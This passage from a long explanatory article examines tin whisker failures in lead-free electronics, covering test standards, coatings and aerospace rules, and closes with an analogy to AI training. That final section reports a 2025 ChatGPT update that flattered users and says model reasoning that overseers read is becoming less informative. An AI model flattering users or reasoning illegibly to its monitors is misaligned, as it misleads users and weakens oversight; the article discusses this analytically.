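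Other whiskers remain after the failure but can be disturbed, missed or melted during the investigation. When someone knocked the Toyota pedal, its short disappeared and the resistance between the outputs rose from about 240 ohms to 3.5 million. Pressing the pedal again brought the short back. Leidecker and colleagues calculate that a meter applying less than 2.6 volts would detect fewer than 2% of bridging whiskers, because of the insulating film on the metal. They kept a 100,000-ohm resistor in series with their own meter so that the test current could not melt the whisker.

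The idea that whiskers caused failures and then disappeared is less convincing for the Toyota complaints than for failed power supplies. NASA estimated that the pedal whisker would melt at about 5 milliamperes in air, but the circuit normally sent less than 1 milliampere through it. A second short to the 5-volt supply would have carried about 5 milliamperes, which might have melted it. Most such whiskers should therefore still have been in the pedals when investigators looked, unless a jolt dislodged them.

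Brusse and Leidecker wrote in 2006 that companies had also told them about numerous whisker problems they did not have permission to publish. They believed that they had found at least 80% of the public literature, and that it represented only "a small fraction" of actual failures. Their group had worked on cases involving paper mills, speedometers, weapon fuzes and new cars that would not start. Their judgment was informed by many unpublished cases, but they did not estimate how small the fraction was. As specialists, they also heard about whiskers far more often than a typical repair shop would.

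Parts that pass the industry's tests may fail later without anyone publishing the details. Pecht and colleagues cite an aerospace standard that mentions reports of whisker failures in the field among parts that had passed JESD201. Most of these reports were unofficial and gave little detail.

Short product lives could hide a real increase. The Camry's pedal failed after about seven years, while consumer electronics typically last three to seven. Many whiskers in phones and laptops would therefore not have time to grow long enough to reach another conductor. The same parts may stay in service much longer in a factory or an aircraft.

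All these biases existed before 2006 as well. They explain why the public record is incomplete, but they could hide an increase only if under-reporting became worse after the ban or if the increase was modest. Under-reporting may well have become worse, since much of the new pure tin went into cheap products that nobody repairs. Publicity can also increase the number of reports. NASA found that complaints of unintended acceleration rose after publicity about Toyota, but not when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle across its models. Publicity may have raised the number of whisker reports before 2006 in the same way.

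### What data would settle the question

The latest publications contain arguments about field experience but little new data. Pecht and colleagues published in July 2025, but their two main figures date from 2023 and 2017. NASA's April 2026 update added no recent cases. There appears to be no public study from 2025 or 2026 that gives the number of parts in service, their age and the number of confirmed whisker failures.

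The most direct study would compare the same product before and after its maker changed the finish from tin-lead to pure tin. Researchers would need to know how many units of each version were in use and for how long, and to examine the failed ones under a microscope using a method that preserves whiskers. If the tin-lead version had 140 failures per million and the pure-tin version had twice as many, they would need to follow roughly 170,000 units of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large carmakers and telecommunications companies have fleets that large and warranty records, but they would have to pay for the examinations and agree to publish the results.

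Inspecting equipment that still works would require far fewer units. NASA found whiskers in at least three of five pedals, which no database of failures could have shown. Electronics built in the first years after the ban are now up to twenty years old, older than any of the HS 601 processors were when they failed. Inspecting a random sample from factories, telephone exchanges and aircraft could show how many pure-tin parts have grown whiskers and how close those whiskers are to another conductor.

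Nuclear plants could provide an easier first check. American operators have to report reactor shutdowns, the number of reactors is known, and the regulator has already compiled whisker events up to 2005. Extending that table to 2026 and adding the plating date of each failed part would separate older pure-tin parts from those that lost their lead because of the ban.

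## Can tests predict whether a coating will grow whiskers?

No existing test can reliably predict how many whiskers a tin coating will grow in use, how long they will get, or when they will appear. The standard tests expose sample parts to heat, humidity and repeated temperature changes for up to five and a half months, and a finish fails if its whiskers grow too long. These tests can catch bad plating. But when a researcher compared them with storage at room temperature, the tests produced far more whiskers than storage did on one finish and fewer on another.

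### The standard tests

The industry had no accepted whisker test in 2001. JEDEC, which writes standards for the semiconductor industry, later published two documents on whisker testing. JESD22-A121 (May 2005) explains how to expose samples and measure their whiskers. JESD201 (March 2006) sets the duration of the tests and the maximum whisker length a buyer should accept.

Both grew out of work by the International Electronics Manufacturing Initiative (iNEMI), an industry research group. In 2004 iNEMI acknowledged that nobody had established how the test conditions related to conditions in the field. It wanted a specification anyway, because companies were already switching to lead-free parts.

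A full program has three tests:

| Test | Conditions | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature cycling | From −55 or −40 °C to 85 °C, about three times an hour | 1,500 cycles (three weeks) |
| Warm, humid storage | 55 °C and 85% relative humidity | 4,000 hours (five and a half months) |
| Room storage | 30 °C and 60% relative humidity | 4,000 hours |

In Circuits Assembly's *Tin Whisker Management Guidelines Part 2*, two engineers who worked on the iNEMI recommendations describe keeping samples at room temperature for four weeks so that some copper-tin compound can form. Testers then heat some of the samples to 215 or 255 °C to imitate soldering with tin-lead or lead-free solder.

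The tests use few samples. EIA's *Environmental Acceptance Requirements for Whisker Susceptibility of Pb-Free Alloy Surface Finishes* (2007), a companion document for capacitors, resistors and similar parts, recommends six components per test, drawn from three plating batches, when the components have many terminals. Inspectors look at 96 terminals and measure the longest whisker on each of the 18 worst. Circuits Assembly reports that engineers sometimes had to inspect at least 200 component legs to find a problem, and that the recommended numbers were a compromise with suppliers. If one leg in 200 had an overlong whisker, inspecting 96 would miss the problem about 62% of the time.

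The permitted whisker length depends on the product. For servers, telecommunications networks and similar equipment (Class 2), the JESD201 draft allowed 40 micrometers in the two storage tests and 45 in temperature cycling. For consumer products, EIA allows 67 micrometers and shortens the storage tests to 1,000 hours. EIA sets no limit for military, aerospace and medical equipment, where it considers pure tin unacceptable.

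The 40-micrometer limit comes mainly from geometry. In the worst case, two whiskers grow straight toward each other, so neither may be longer than half the gap. The engineers halved that length again as a safety margin, which gives a limit of 40 micrometers for a 160-micrometer gap. They accepted a smaller margin for the most closely spaced legs. The margin had to cover measurement error and the unknown relationship between the test and real use, but no experiment had shown that a factor of two was enough.

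Errors in measuring whiskers can be large. A whisker 70 micrometers long that rises at 60° from the surface looks only 35 micrometers long from above. Inspectors following the standards therefore tilt each sample until they see the whisker side-on. For a University of Maryland master's thesis, *Evaluation of Environmental Tests for Tin Whisker Assessment*, Panashchenko (2009) asked seven experienced microscope users to do this. Their average error was 20%. For one nearly upright whisker, their average measurement was 440 micrometers, when the actual length was about 763. Calculating the length from two pictures taken at different angles reduced the average error to 7%, even though most of the 15 people who tried that method had never worked with whiskers.

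### What an acceleration factor does

Engineers often test a product under harsh conditions to learn in weeks what would otherwise take years. To interpret the result, they need an acceleration factor, the number that converts time in the test into time in normal use.

Electrolytic capacitors have a simple one. They contain a liquid that slowly escapes through the seal, and heat speeds up the loss. By a common rule of thumb, their life halves for every 10 °C rise in temperature:

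acceleration factor = 2^((test temperature − normal temperature) / 10 °C)

A capacitor that lasts 2,000 hours at 105 °C should therefore last 16 times as long at 65 °C, or 32,000 hours (a little under four years). The rule works because heat speeds up the process that causes the failure without also counteracting it.

Heat has two opposing effects on a tin coating. It makes copper and tin react faster, which adds stress, but it also makes the tin creep faster, which relieves stress. In the Brown University model, the rate of creep rises with the eighth power of the stress. Suppose that warming a coating tripled the speed of the reaction and made creep ten times as fast at any given stress. The steady stress would change by a factor of

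(3 / 10)^(1/8) ≈ 0.86

A coating at 19 MPa would drop to about 16 MPa, just below the 17 MPa the Brown group estimated was needed to start a new whisker. The warmer sample could then stay free of whiskers while the cooler one grew them.

In some experiments, hotter conditions have produced fewer whiskers. Panashchenko cites two studies that found more whiskers at 20 to 25 °C than in dry storage at 50 °C. In another study, from 2001, cycling between −55 and 85 °C produced far more whisker growth than cycling between −35 and 125 °C, although the second range is wider and much hotter. Manufacturers also bake freshly plated parts at 150 °C for an hour to reduce whiskers.

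Humidity also complicates testing because it can corrode the tin. When iNEMI stored samples in ten combinations of heat and humidity, the whiskers on corroded samples grew mostly in or near the corroded patches. JEDEC now lets testers discard corroded samples. This keeps them from counting whiskers that would never grow in a dry office, but it also removes evidence about how the finish would behave in damp conditions.

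Tin on alloy 42 is a partial exception. Most of its stress comes from changes in temperature, so the size of the change is a reasonable guide. An international standard that Panashchenko describes gives a formula in which the necessary number of cycles falls with the 2.8th power of the temperature range. One cycle from −55 to 85 °C would then count for about 33 everyday cycles of 40 °C. The standard has no such formula for tin on copper. In *DoD Lead-free Electronics Risk Mitigation*, a 2017 training course for US defense engineers, Osterman, Meschter and colleagues said there was still no accepted acceleration factor for whiskers.

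### Tests compared with room storage

Without an acceleration factor, the only way to check a whisker test is to leave matching samples on a shelf and wait. Panashchenko did this for the standard temperature cycles and warm, humid storage, using three kinds of tin coating.

The first was a commercial finish, about 7.5 micrometers of tin on copper, and half the samples had a nickel layer under the tin. All 16 samples spent two and a half years at room temperature without growing a whisker. Twelve then went through 1,000 temperature cycles and two months at 60 °C and 85% humidity, while the other four stayed on the shelf.

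For the second experiment, Panashchenko plated 4 to 7 micrometers of tin onto 21 copper squares and divided them into seven sets of three. One set went through 1,000 temperature cycles, one spent 3,000 hours in warm, humid storage, and four went through both in various orders. The last set stayed at about 23 °C and 50% humidity.

The third used six brass samples with 9 micrometers of tin from an experimental plating process. After four months on the shelf, three went through 1,000 temperature cycles and three spent a year at 60 °C and 85% humidity. All six then went back to room temperature.

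| Coating | Longest whisker during the tests | Longest whisker at room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial tin on copper | 256 micrometers | None in about five years |
| Laboratory tin on copper | 39 micrometers | 61 micrometers after 180 days |
| Tin on brass, temperature cycling | None | None one year after the test; 4,143 micrometers after two |
| Tin on brass, humid storage | 194 micrometers | No further growth in the year after the test |

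The commercial finish grew far more whiskers in the tests than in storage. The tested samples grew roughly 1,900 whiskers per square millimeter with nickel and 3,000 without it, while the four control samples grew none. In the two years after the tests, the tested samples showed no further growth.

The laboratory finish, by contrast, grew more whiskers on the shelf than in any sequence of tests. After 1,000 temperature cycles it had about 13 whiskers per square millimeter, up to 33 micrometers long. Matching samples of the same age on the shelf had 32 per square millimeter, up to 38 micrometers long. With a 40-micrometer limit, this finish would have passed both harsh tests as Panashchenko ran them, yet whiskers on the shelf had reached 49 micrometers by day 149. The full JEDEC program might still have detected the problem, because its mildest test is 4,000 hours of room storage.

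The brass samples are the most worrying, because a finish that grew no whiskers during temperature cycling later grew one more than 4 millimeters long. But the experiment had no samples that stayed on the shelf throughout, so it can't show whether cycling delayed the whiskers, promoted them or had no effect.

Panashchenko concluded that the tests do not reliably predict future whisker growth, and that running them in sequence does not help. The study was small, with only three samples per condition in two of the experiments. The commercial samples were also two and a half years old when testing began, but JEDEC's tests are meant for newly plated parts. A single conversion factor would still not work, because the same conditions overestimated growth on some coatings and underestimated it on others.

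### Longer waits

A larger study, *Tin Whisker Test Method Development* (Schroeder, Bush and colleagues, 2006), tried iNEMI's proposed tests on 15 finishes. Temperature cycling and hot, humid storage grew whiskers on every lead-free tin finish, while few finishes had any after 10,000 hours in an air-conditioned office. The study similarly found that short tests could not predict which finishes would grow the longest whiskers. The researchers thought the time before the first whisker might better indicate how a finish would do in other environments. They still considered 4,000 hours and 1,500 cycles reasonable durations. Their results led JEDEC to lower the humidity in the hot test and inspect more legs.

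Some finishes grow whiskers only after the tests have ended. CALCE (2015), the University of Maryland center where Panashchenko worked, describes a Japanese study in which heat treatment delayed the first whiskers for 20,000 hours, five times the length of the standard storage test. The center also had tin samples that stayed dormant for four years and then, according to Osterman and colleagues, grew "phenomenal whiskers".

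NASA describes a case in which whiskers caused a short circuit after about 20 years, although earlier publications had given the impression that growth ended within eight to ten. Nobody knows whether those whiskers started late or grew slowly all along. A careful inspection could catch slow growth early but could not reveal a whisker that had yet to start growing.

Very few experiments run that long. *An investigation of tin whisker growth over a 32-year period* reports on tin-plated rings, some under mechanical stress, that researchers kept in a dry container at room temperature for about 70 times as long as JEDEC's storage test. Such a study can show what a coating eventually does, but no manufacturer can wait 32 years to approve a finish, and by then the plating process would probably have changed.

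### What three clean samples can show

Murata's test of its ceramic capacitors used too few samples to reveal much about a rare failure. According to Pecht and colleagues, the company put three samples through each of three conditions: 4,000 hours at 30 °C and 60% humidity, 4,000 hours at 55 °C and 85% humidity, and 1,500 rapid changes between −55 and 85 °C. A sample failed if it had a whisker of 10 micrometers or longer, a much stricter limit than JEDEC's 40.

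Suppose that a fraction p of all capacitors would fail such a test. The chance that n randomly chosen samples all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still gives the samples a 5% chance of all passing is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Samples tested, all clean | Highest failure rate not ruled out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 96 | 3% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

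If one capacitor in a thousand would fail, a sample of three would include a bad one only about 0.3% of the time. To show that fewer than one in a million would fail, Murata would have to test about 3 million capacitors and inspect every one under a microscope.

Counting each capacitor as a single trial may understate the evidence. Each one has a great many tin grains, any of which could grow a whisker, so three whisker-free capacitors are stronger evidence against a uniformly bad finish than three single trials would be. They are much weaker evidence against a fault that affects one plating batch in fifty, particularly if all three came from the same batch.

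In a much larger test, engineers at the avionics maker Rockwell Collins kept connectors at 85 °C and 85% humidity and inspected 14,580 legs. Two legs had whiskers, both shorter than 40 micrometers, according to SMT Magazine's *Tin Whisker Risk Assessment of a Tin Surface Finished Connector* (2015). Someone who checked only 96 of those legs would have had about a 1.3% chance of seeing either.

Murata's field record covers more capacitors than a laboratory could test, so it can reveal very rare faults, but only if somebody finds and reports them. Laboratory inspectors look directly for whiskers, but on a handful of parts and for only a few months.

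Murata's *Reliability Technology* says that the company's tests can reproduce in a short time the way whiskers really grow. They may, but a customer still can't tell from this how many years of use a test represents. Pecht and colleagues, who are generally sympathetic to lead-free parts, also say that Murata's results can't be extrapolated to longer times or different conditions without acceleration factors.

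### Parts that passed and later failed

There is little evidence that parts have passed JESD201 and then failed in use. It consists mostly of the unofficial reports mentioned in the previous edition of SAE International's *Standard for Mitigating the Effects of Tin Whiskers* (2025). Pecht and colleagues repeat the claim without naming a part, a manufacturer or a number of failures. An outsider cannot check whether the failed parts had the same plating as the samples that passed, or whether the manufacturer ran the test properly.

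According to Osterman and colleagues, JESD201 aims for no whisker longer than 50 micrometers within two years, so a part could pass and still short after ten years without contradicting its test result. They call the standard insufficient for military equipment with a long service life. JEDEC's 2008 edition of JESD22-A121 also warns that the tests "have not been correlated with longer environmental exposures of components in service", and its *Environmental Acceptance Requirements for Tin Whisker Susceptibility* (2008) says that the method may not be enough for military and aerospace uses.

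A product may also stress a part in ways the test did not. Machines press some connector pins, for example, into slightly undersized holes to hold them in place, which squeezes the tin. A pin that grew no whiskers while loose in a test chamber could still grow them in a circuit board. EIA therefore advises testing such parts in the position in which customers will use them.

### Screening out bad plating

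The best argument for the tests is that they can expose a poor plating process before its parts reach customers. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, shows two tin finishes after 1,000 temperature cycles, one with whiskers, from a poorly adjusted process, and one from an optimized process. Engineers also had early success linking whisker growth in the test to the orientation of the tin grains, which they could measure with X-rays. If that link holds up, a plater could adjust a process without waiting weeks for whiskers to appear.

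iNEMI defends its program in similar terms. It says that testing, together with precautions in manufacturing, cannot eliminate whisker failures but will significantly reduce the risk. The aerospace standard that mentions the failures also sees no harm in choosing tested parts and accepts that the tests may help to prevent early failures. It warns customers who need longer service not to read too much into the results.

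If no whiskers appear in temperature cycling or humid storage, the carmakers' version requires the supplier to show that the same conditions can grow whiskers on another sample. Pecht and colleagues note that this does not apply to room storage. The requirement protects buyers from a faulty test chamber, but not from a finish that grows whiskers only after the test ends.

Screening works best when a manufacturer compares a process with its own past results. If a finish that normally grows 10-micrometer whiskers in the humid test grows 60-micrometer ones, something in the plating has probably changed, even if no one knows how either length would affect a product. Comparing different finishes is riskier. The commercial finish in Panashchenko's study would have failed a 40-micrometer limit even though it grew no whiskers in five years on the shelf, so a buyer who relied on the test could have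 rejected it and chosen a worse one.

A one-time test also cannot detect later changes in the plating bath, such as contamination with copper. The iNEMI engineers therefore recommended taking samples at least once a month, storing them at 60% humidity or more, and inspecting them six months after plating. By the time an inspector finds a problem, the manufacturer may already have shipped six months of production.

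## How do manufacturers keep whiskers from causing failures?

Component makers try to plate tin that grows fewer whiskers, and equipment makers try to stop the remaining whiskers from reaching another conductor. No measure works every time, so makers of critical equipment usually combine several. The best long-term evidence is for a polyurethane coating about 50 micrometers thick. In a NASA experiment, no whisker had pierced a coating of that thickness after 23 years, though whiskers came through where it was thinner. Aerospace companies follow a standard, GEIA-STD-0005-2, that bases the precautions on the consequences of a failure, though some specialists now consider it too strict.

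### Plating and heat treatment

Most makers of capacitors, resistors and similar parts begin by choosing matte tin. IEC's *Process management for avionics* (2011), an international version of the aerospace standard, defines matte tin as having grains of typically 1 micrometer or more and less than 0.05% carbon. Bright tin has grains of 0.5 to 0.8 micrometers, 0.2 to 1% carbon and more internal stress. Matte tin still reacts with copper, and it grew whiskers in the Osaka study.

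The precautions manufacturers describe can be hard to reconcile with the research. According to Pecht and colleagues, the capacitor maker KEMET lists a smaller grain size among its measures, although matte tin is defined partly by its larger grains. They also report that TDK adds elements such as nickel or copper to its tin, but both made whiskers worse in laboratory tests.

A layer of nickel under the tin keeps copper from entering it, which removes the main source of stress on copper parts. The nickel does not reduce stress from bending, corrosion or temperature changes. In Panashchenko's harsh tests, the commercial samples with nickel grew only about a third fewer whiskers than those without it.

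Baking freshly plated parts relaxes the stress left by plating, but engineers disagree about how much this helps. In *Tin Whisker Risk Mitigation for High-Reliability Systems Integrators and Designers*, Pinsky and Lambert stopped giving credit for baking in their method of scoring whisker risk because they concluded that it gave no meaningful protection. But in the Japanese study that CALCE described, heat treatment delayed the first whiskers for a little over two years, which is valuable in a phone but almost no use in an aircraft.

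Manufacturers can also melt the tin and let it solidify again. ECIA, a trade association for component makers, lists this among accepted practices, along with nickel layers and baking. It adds that suppliers "in no way" guarantee that parts that pass its whisker tests will not fail because of whiskers.

### Replacing the finish with tin-lead

If a part is sold only with a pure tin finish, the equipment maker can replace the finish. In hot solder dipping, a machine lowers the component's legs into molten tin-lead, which replaces the original tin. For chips that have balls of solder underneath instead of legs, a specialist replaces the lead-free balls with tin-lead ones, a process called reballing. Dipping heats the part above the melting point of its finish once, and reballing does so at least twice. Pecht and colleagues say that most parts can withstand this, but that the extra handling may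 damage some.

Dipping protects only the surfaces that the solder reaches. *Long Term Investigation of Urethane Conformal Coating Against Tin Whisker Growth* (Panashchenko, Brusse and Leidecker, 2010) shows diodes that were not dipped before assembly, including one with a whisker that had grown from its leg to a bare track on the circuit board.

Ordinary assembly with tin-lead solder can give the same protection if the solder covers the whole terminal. Osterman and colleagues say that the ratio of a terminal's height to its length may help predict whether it will, since solder has a shorter distance to climb on a low terminal. Under the aerospace standard, manufacturers can use this method only if they have verified complete coverage.

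### Keeping conductors apart

With wider spacing, a whisker must grow longer to bridge two conductors, but a very bad finish can grow whiskers long enough to bridge any spacing that fits on a circuit board. On NASA's uncoated test strips, which engineers had designed to grow whiskers, the lengths after 11 years followed a log-normal distribution with a median of 150 micrometers. Based on the spread that Panashchenko and colleagues report, about one whisker in 20 would be longer than 1 millimeter and one in 80 longer than 2 millimeters. At about 50 whiskers per square millimeter, every 5 square millimeters of tin would have roughly three whiskers longer than 2 millimeters. Most would point away from the nearest conductor, and a better finish would grow far fewer.

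Voltage can also pull a whisker toward a conductor it would otherwise miss. Kadesch and Brusse, in *The Continuing Dangers of Tin Whiskers*, describe a whisker on a relay that bent toward a probe about a millimeter away when they applied 50 volts to the probe. The whisker sprang back when they removed the voltage, and it did not break even after they repeated this hundreds of times.

Circuit designers can move components apart, but the component maker sets the distance between the legs of a chip. The equipment maker therefore has to rely on a barrier for the closest conductors.

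### How a coating stops a whisker

A conformal coating is a thin polymer layer that equipment makers apply over the assembled circuit board. It can hold down whiskers that grow beneath it, block whiskers from elsewhere, and insulate the conductors from loose ones.

The coating works mainly because long whiskers bend easily. For a whisker fixed at its base with its tip held in place, Panashchenko and colleagues give the force at which it buckles as approximately

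F = π³Ed⁴ / (32L²)

where E is the stiffness of tin, about 50 gigapascals, d is the whisker's diameter and L is its length. A whisker 3.4 micrometers thick and 150 micrometers long can push with about 0.3 millinewtons, the weight of 30 milligrams. If it grows to 1 millimeter, it can push only a forty-fourth as hard. A whisker that crosses a gap will therefore usually buckle against a coated surface on the other side. The same presentation includes a photograph of this happening to long whiskers that had grown from an uncoated rail toward a coated board.

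A whisker starting under the coating is short and stiff, so it can lift the polymer into a shape like a circus tent. The edge of the tent gets longer as the whisker grows, and the force needed to peel more coating off the tin rises in proportion to L. Meanwhile, the force that the whisker can exert falls with L². The whisker buckles when the two forces are equal, at a length given by

L³ ∝ d⁴

A whisker twice as thick can lift the coating into a tent about 2.5 times as high before the whisker buckles. If the coating tears first, the whisker pokes through. The polyurethane that NASA tested holds together better than it sticks to tin, so it tends to lift instead of tearing.

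### NASA's coating experiment

In December 1998, after the loss of Galaxy IV, NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center began testing Uralane 5750, a polyurethane coating common on spacecraft and now called Arathane 5750. The engineers bought brass strips with about 5 micrometers of bright tin, a combination known to grow many whiskers, and scratched some areas with a knife to encourage more. They coated half of each strip, aiming for a thickness of 2 mils (51 micrometers), and left the other half bare.

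Kadesch and Brusse reported the results after two and a half years, and Panashchenko and colleagues reported them after 11 years. Epp Schmidt, Brusse and colleagues published the latest update, *Long-Term Tin Whisker Risk Mitigation using a Conformal Coating*, in 2023.

| Update | Time in storage | Coating about 50 micrometers thick | Thinner areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadesch and Brusse | 2.5 years | No whiskers came through | One whisker came through about 6 micrometers |
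| Panashchenko and colleagues | 11 years | No whiskers came through | Whiskers lifted about 13 micrometers and pierced about 2.5 |
| Epp Schmidt and colleagues | 23 years | No whiskers came through | Whiskers came through where the coating thinned out |

The thick coating did better than Kadesch and Brusse had expected. They had thought that whiskers would eventually pierce it, and that even 250 micrometers might not be enough for the longest missions. After 11 years, the team had found no breach in more than 600 square millimeters of it. At the density on the bare tin, that area would have had about 30,000 whiskers.

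The coating did not stop whiskers from forming. After four months, the coated halves had four to five times as many small growths as the bare halves. The numbers were about equal after a year, and at later inspections the coated halves had fewer.

The 2023 update also suggests that the coating may have little margin. Epp Schmidt and colleagues measured a trapped whisker 34.5 micrometers tall, two-thirds of the way through the polyurethane, with 17.2 micrometers left above it. They re-examined only two of the 14 strips, at 30 randomly chosen places. Overall, the results are good evidence for one coating in an office, but they are less informative about spacecraft or aircraft, where vibration and repeated heating could weaken the polymer.

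### Thin edges and damp air

Other tests also show that thickness matters, but coatings that work in drier air can fail in high humidity. Panashchenko and colleagues summarize experiments at Boeing in which acrylic, silicone and urethane acrylate coatings, 25 and 76 micrometers thick, contained whiskers in room air. At 25 °C and 95% humidity, whiskers pierced all three materials. SMT007 Magazine describes tests on bent strips of alloy 42 in which whiskers pierced 25 micrometers of either acrylic or polyurethane. At 51 micrometers, they pierced the acrylic but only lifted the polyurethane. At 76 micrometers, they neither pierced nor lifted either coating.

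Parylene, a polymer that manufacturers deposit from a vapor, can work in much thinner layers. At Lockheed Martin, a 13-micrometer layer showed no damage after five years at 50 °C and moderate humidity, while whiskers pierced 25-micrometer layers of acrylic and polyurethane. But *Long-term thermal aging of parylene conformal coatings under high humidity* reports that long exposure to heat and moisture made parylene brittle and loosened it from the tin. Thin whiskers then buckled and spread along the gap under the coating, and thicker ones broke through it.

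Real component legs are harder to coat than flat strips because liquid coatings run thin at corners. Starkey (2016), in *Tin Whisker Mitigation Methodologies*, reports that in experiments at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, most failures were at the edges of the plated metal, where the coating went around a right angle. The laboratory then tested coated circuit boards with 24 chips each. All the uncoated boards had extensive whiskers before any of the coated ones showed signs of trouble, so even an imperfect coating delayed the problem.

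The coating Arathane glows under ultraviolet light, which helps inspectors find places it missed. Thin spots are harder to see than bare ones, and a whisker may be able to grow through them.

### Checking the finish with X-rays

To choose the right precautions, an equipment maker needs to know which parts have pure tin. Panashchenko and colleagues say that the surfaces blamed for Galaxy IV's failure had been certified as tin-lead. Pinsky and Lambert say that some suppliers have also switched to pure tin without changing the part number.

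Inspectors therefore test incoming parts by X-ray fluorescence. The instrument shines X-rays on the finish, and each element in the finish gives off X-rays at its own energies, so the inspector can measure the share of lead without damaging the part.

Testing a sample of parts can miss pure tin. For critical equipment at the second-strictest level of the aerospace standard, IEC's 2011 text recommends testing at least one part from every lot. That works if all the parts in a lot came from the same plating bath. But if a distributor has mixed two batches and a tenth of the parts are pure tin, a single test will miss the tin 90% of the time. Testing only the outside of a relay will also miss pure tin on the mechanism inside.

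### The aerospace standard

Under GEIA-STD-0005-2, first published in 2006, the customer chooses one of five control levels and the supplier documents how it meets that level. The rules below follow IEC's *Process management for avionics* (2012), which adapts the standard's 2012 revision. The IEC text describes types of equipment more often than specific products, so most of the examples come from another five-level scheme, which Pinsky and Lambert proposed at the defense company Raytheon. The two schemes match only approximately.

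| Level | Rule for lead-free tin finishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No restriction | A household gadget or a prototype |
| 2A | Allowed, except in uses that the customer or the design rules exclude | Electronics in commercial transport |
| 2B | Allowed for listed families of parts, with protective measures | Ground-based military radar |
| 2C | Avoided where possible; the customer must approve each use | A tactical missile |
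| 3 | Prohibited | A satellite |

At levels 2B and 2C, the distance between conductors determines which coatings are acceptable. Osterman and colleagues list minimum gaps for parylene of 150 micrometers at 2B and 250 at 2C, and for other coatings, 250 and 500 micrometers. A company can also seal a part in hard resin, block whiskers with a solid barrier, or show by analysis that a short would do little harm. IEC's 2011 text recommends at least two protective measures at level 2B. Meggitt Avionics' *Lead-Free control and Tin whisker mitigation plan* (2024) follows that advice, with two measures for every use of pure tin.

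The choice of level depends on how the equipment will fail as well as on how many whiskers it may grow. IEC compares a circuit board that is always on with the same board in a stored missile. Whiskers on the always-on board may cause faults one at a time as they grow. The board in the missile could grow many long whiskers before it is powered on, and the shorts would appear only after launch.

Engineers cannot reliably turn such judgments into a probability. Pinsky and Lambert's scoring method multiplies ratings for whisker growth by ratings for spacing and surroundings, and reports the result on a logarithmic scale. Raising the lead content from under 0.2% to over 3% lowers the score by 4 points, a factor of 10,000. The score is useful for comparing parts, but the IEC says research still does not allow accurate estimates of the risk itself.

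The strictest level is less common than the industry's reputation suggests. Pecht and colleagues were told that 2B is the most widely used level in aerospace and defense, and that 2C and 3 are more common for spacecraft and missiles. Starkey's account of a British industry meeting puts typical military work at 2B or, more likely, 2C. NASA (2021) has also replaced the ban on pure tin in its spacecraft materials standard with controls on the metal's use, but it keeps a separate ban for electronic parts.

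### Is the standard too strict?

Pecht and colleagues argued in July 2025 that the standard is "ultra-conservative and not cost effective". They consider levels 1 and 2A acceptable for most electronics. For medical, aerospace and defense equipment, they would start with parts that have passed JESD201 and add coatings or other protection where the risk is higher. They say this could cut costs by as much as a factor of ten, because companies would no longer have to refinish parts sold only with pure tin. It would also let companies use newer components. They expect the equipment to be more reliable than equipment with refinished parts, because handling during refinishing can introduce defects.

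The argument about damage is plausible, but the article gives no calculation to support the tenfold saving and no failure rates for refinished parts. Without those rates, nobody can tell whether refinishing prevents more failures than it causes.

Even a tenfold saving on parts can be small compared with the cost of a failure. Suppose refinishing raises the price of 1,000 parts from $10 to $100 each, an extra $90,000. On a satellite worth $300 million, that expense is justified if it lowers the chance of losing the satellite by 0.03 percentage points. On ground equipment that a technician can repair for $5,000, it could never pay for itself. Pecht and colleagues accept part of this reasoning, writing that levels 2C and 3 may be justified where a failure would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

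Caution is most justified for equipment that must work for decades or that nobody can reach. Whiskers on NASA's bare strips were still growing after 23 years, though more slowly than before, and Epp Schmidt and colleagues say they cannot predict which grains will grow or how many whiskers will form. Small risks also cause regular failures in large fleets. Osterman and colleagues describe a typical military electronics box with 18,811 component legs. Building 1,000 such boxes a year for ten years would put about 188 million legs into service, and if one in a million shorted, there would be about 188 failures.

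The 2025 article is also a marked change of emphasis for CALCE, where three of its four authors work. NASA's list of whisker literature includes two CALCE papers from 2002 on the risks that pure tin coatings pose to high-reliability electronics. In 2017 Osterman, a co-author of the 2025 article, helped present the training course that called JESD201 insufficient for long-term military use. The course described whisker risk as "unquantifiable today" and warned against cost-cutting and complacency about testing.

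Eight more years of lead-free products in service are a fair reason to revise a judgment, particularly about similar equipment. They are a weaker reason for spacecraft and stored missiles, because the 2025 article still gives no way to convert test results into years of use. The two positions are closer than their wording suggests, since both recommend coatings and level 2 of the standard already requires parts to pass JESD201. Customers can choose level 1 or 2A, so much of the complaint is about customers who demand level 3 for equipment that does not need it.

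The military research program SERDP/ESTCP warns that the risk to defense equipment keeps growing as each generation of consumer parts brings new materials and smaller design margins. One of its projects developed coatings filled with nanoparticles to resist whiskers for longer. Osterman also co-leads a US defense project on solder performance and reliability that runs from 2021 to 2026.

SAE International published a revision of the standard on 2 December 2025, five months after the critical article. The revision still calls for documented steps against whiskers, and it covers both electronic components and nearby mechanical hardware.

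## What does the case show about changing how AI systems are trained?

AI developers can lose a safeguard much as the electronics industry lost the protection of lead, when they change something for an unrelated reason and their tests do not measure what the old version prevented. This happened in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT flatter its users, although OpenAI withdrew the update within days. More slowly, the written reasoning of AI models, which overseers read to catch misbehavior, is becoming less informative. Developers predicted that loss and are measuring it. The whisker case is most useful as a guide to procedure, such as keeping the old version and comparing it with the new one in use. It cannot show that any particular change to training will do harm.

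### The argument in five steps

The argument from tin whiskers to other technologies runs like this:

1. Engineers use a component for one purpose.
2. The component also suppresses a fault.
3. Someone removes the component for a reason that has nothing to do with the fault.
4. The replacement passes the existing tests, because they measure the original purpose and not the fault.
5. The fault appears later, when the old component is hard to bring back.

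Lead fits this pattern only in part. Some engineers had specified tin-lead finishes partly to prevent whiskers, so the protection was not entirely accidental. Whisker tests existed by the time the ban took effect, though nobody knew how many years of use a test result represented. No public count shows that failures rose after the ban.

The argument therefore can't rest on a wave of failures caused by the law, and the well-known satellite relays were older than the ban. The case shows, more narrowly, that a replacement can do every intended job as well as the original and still lack a protection the original gave.

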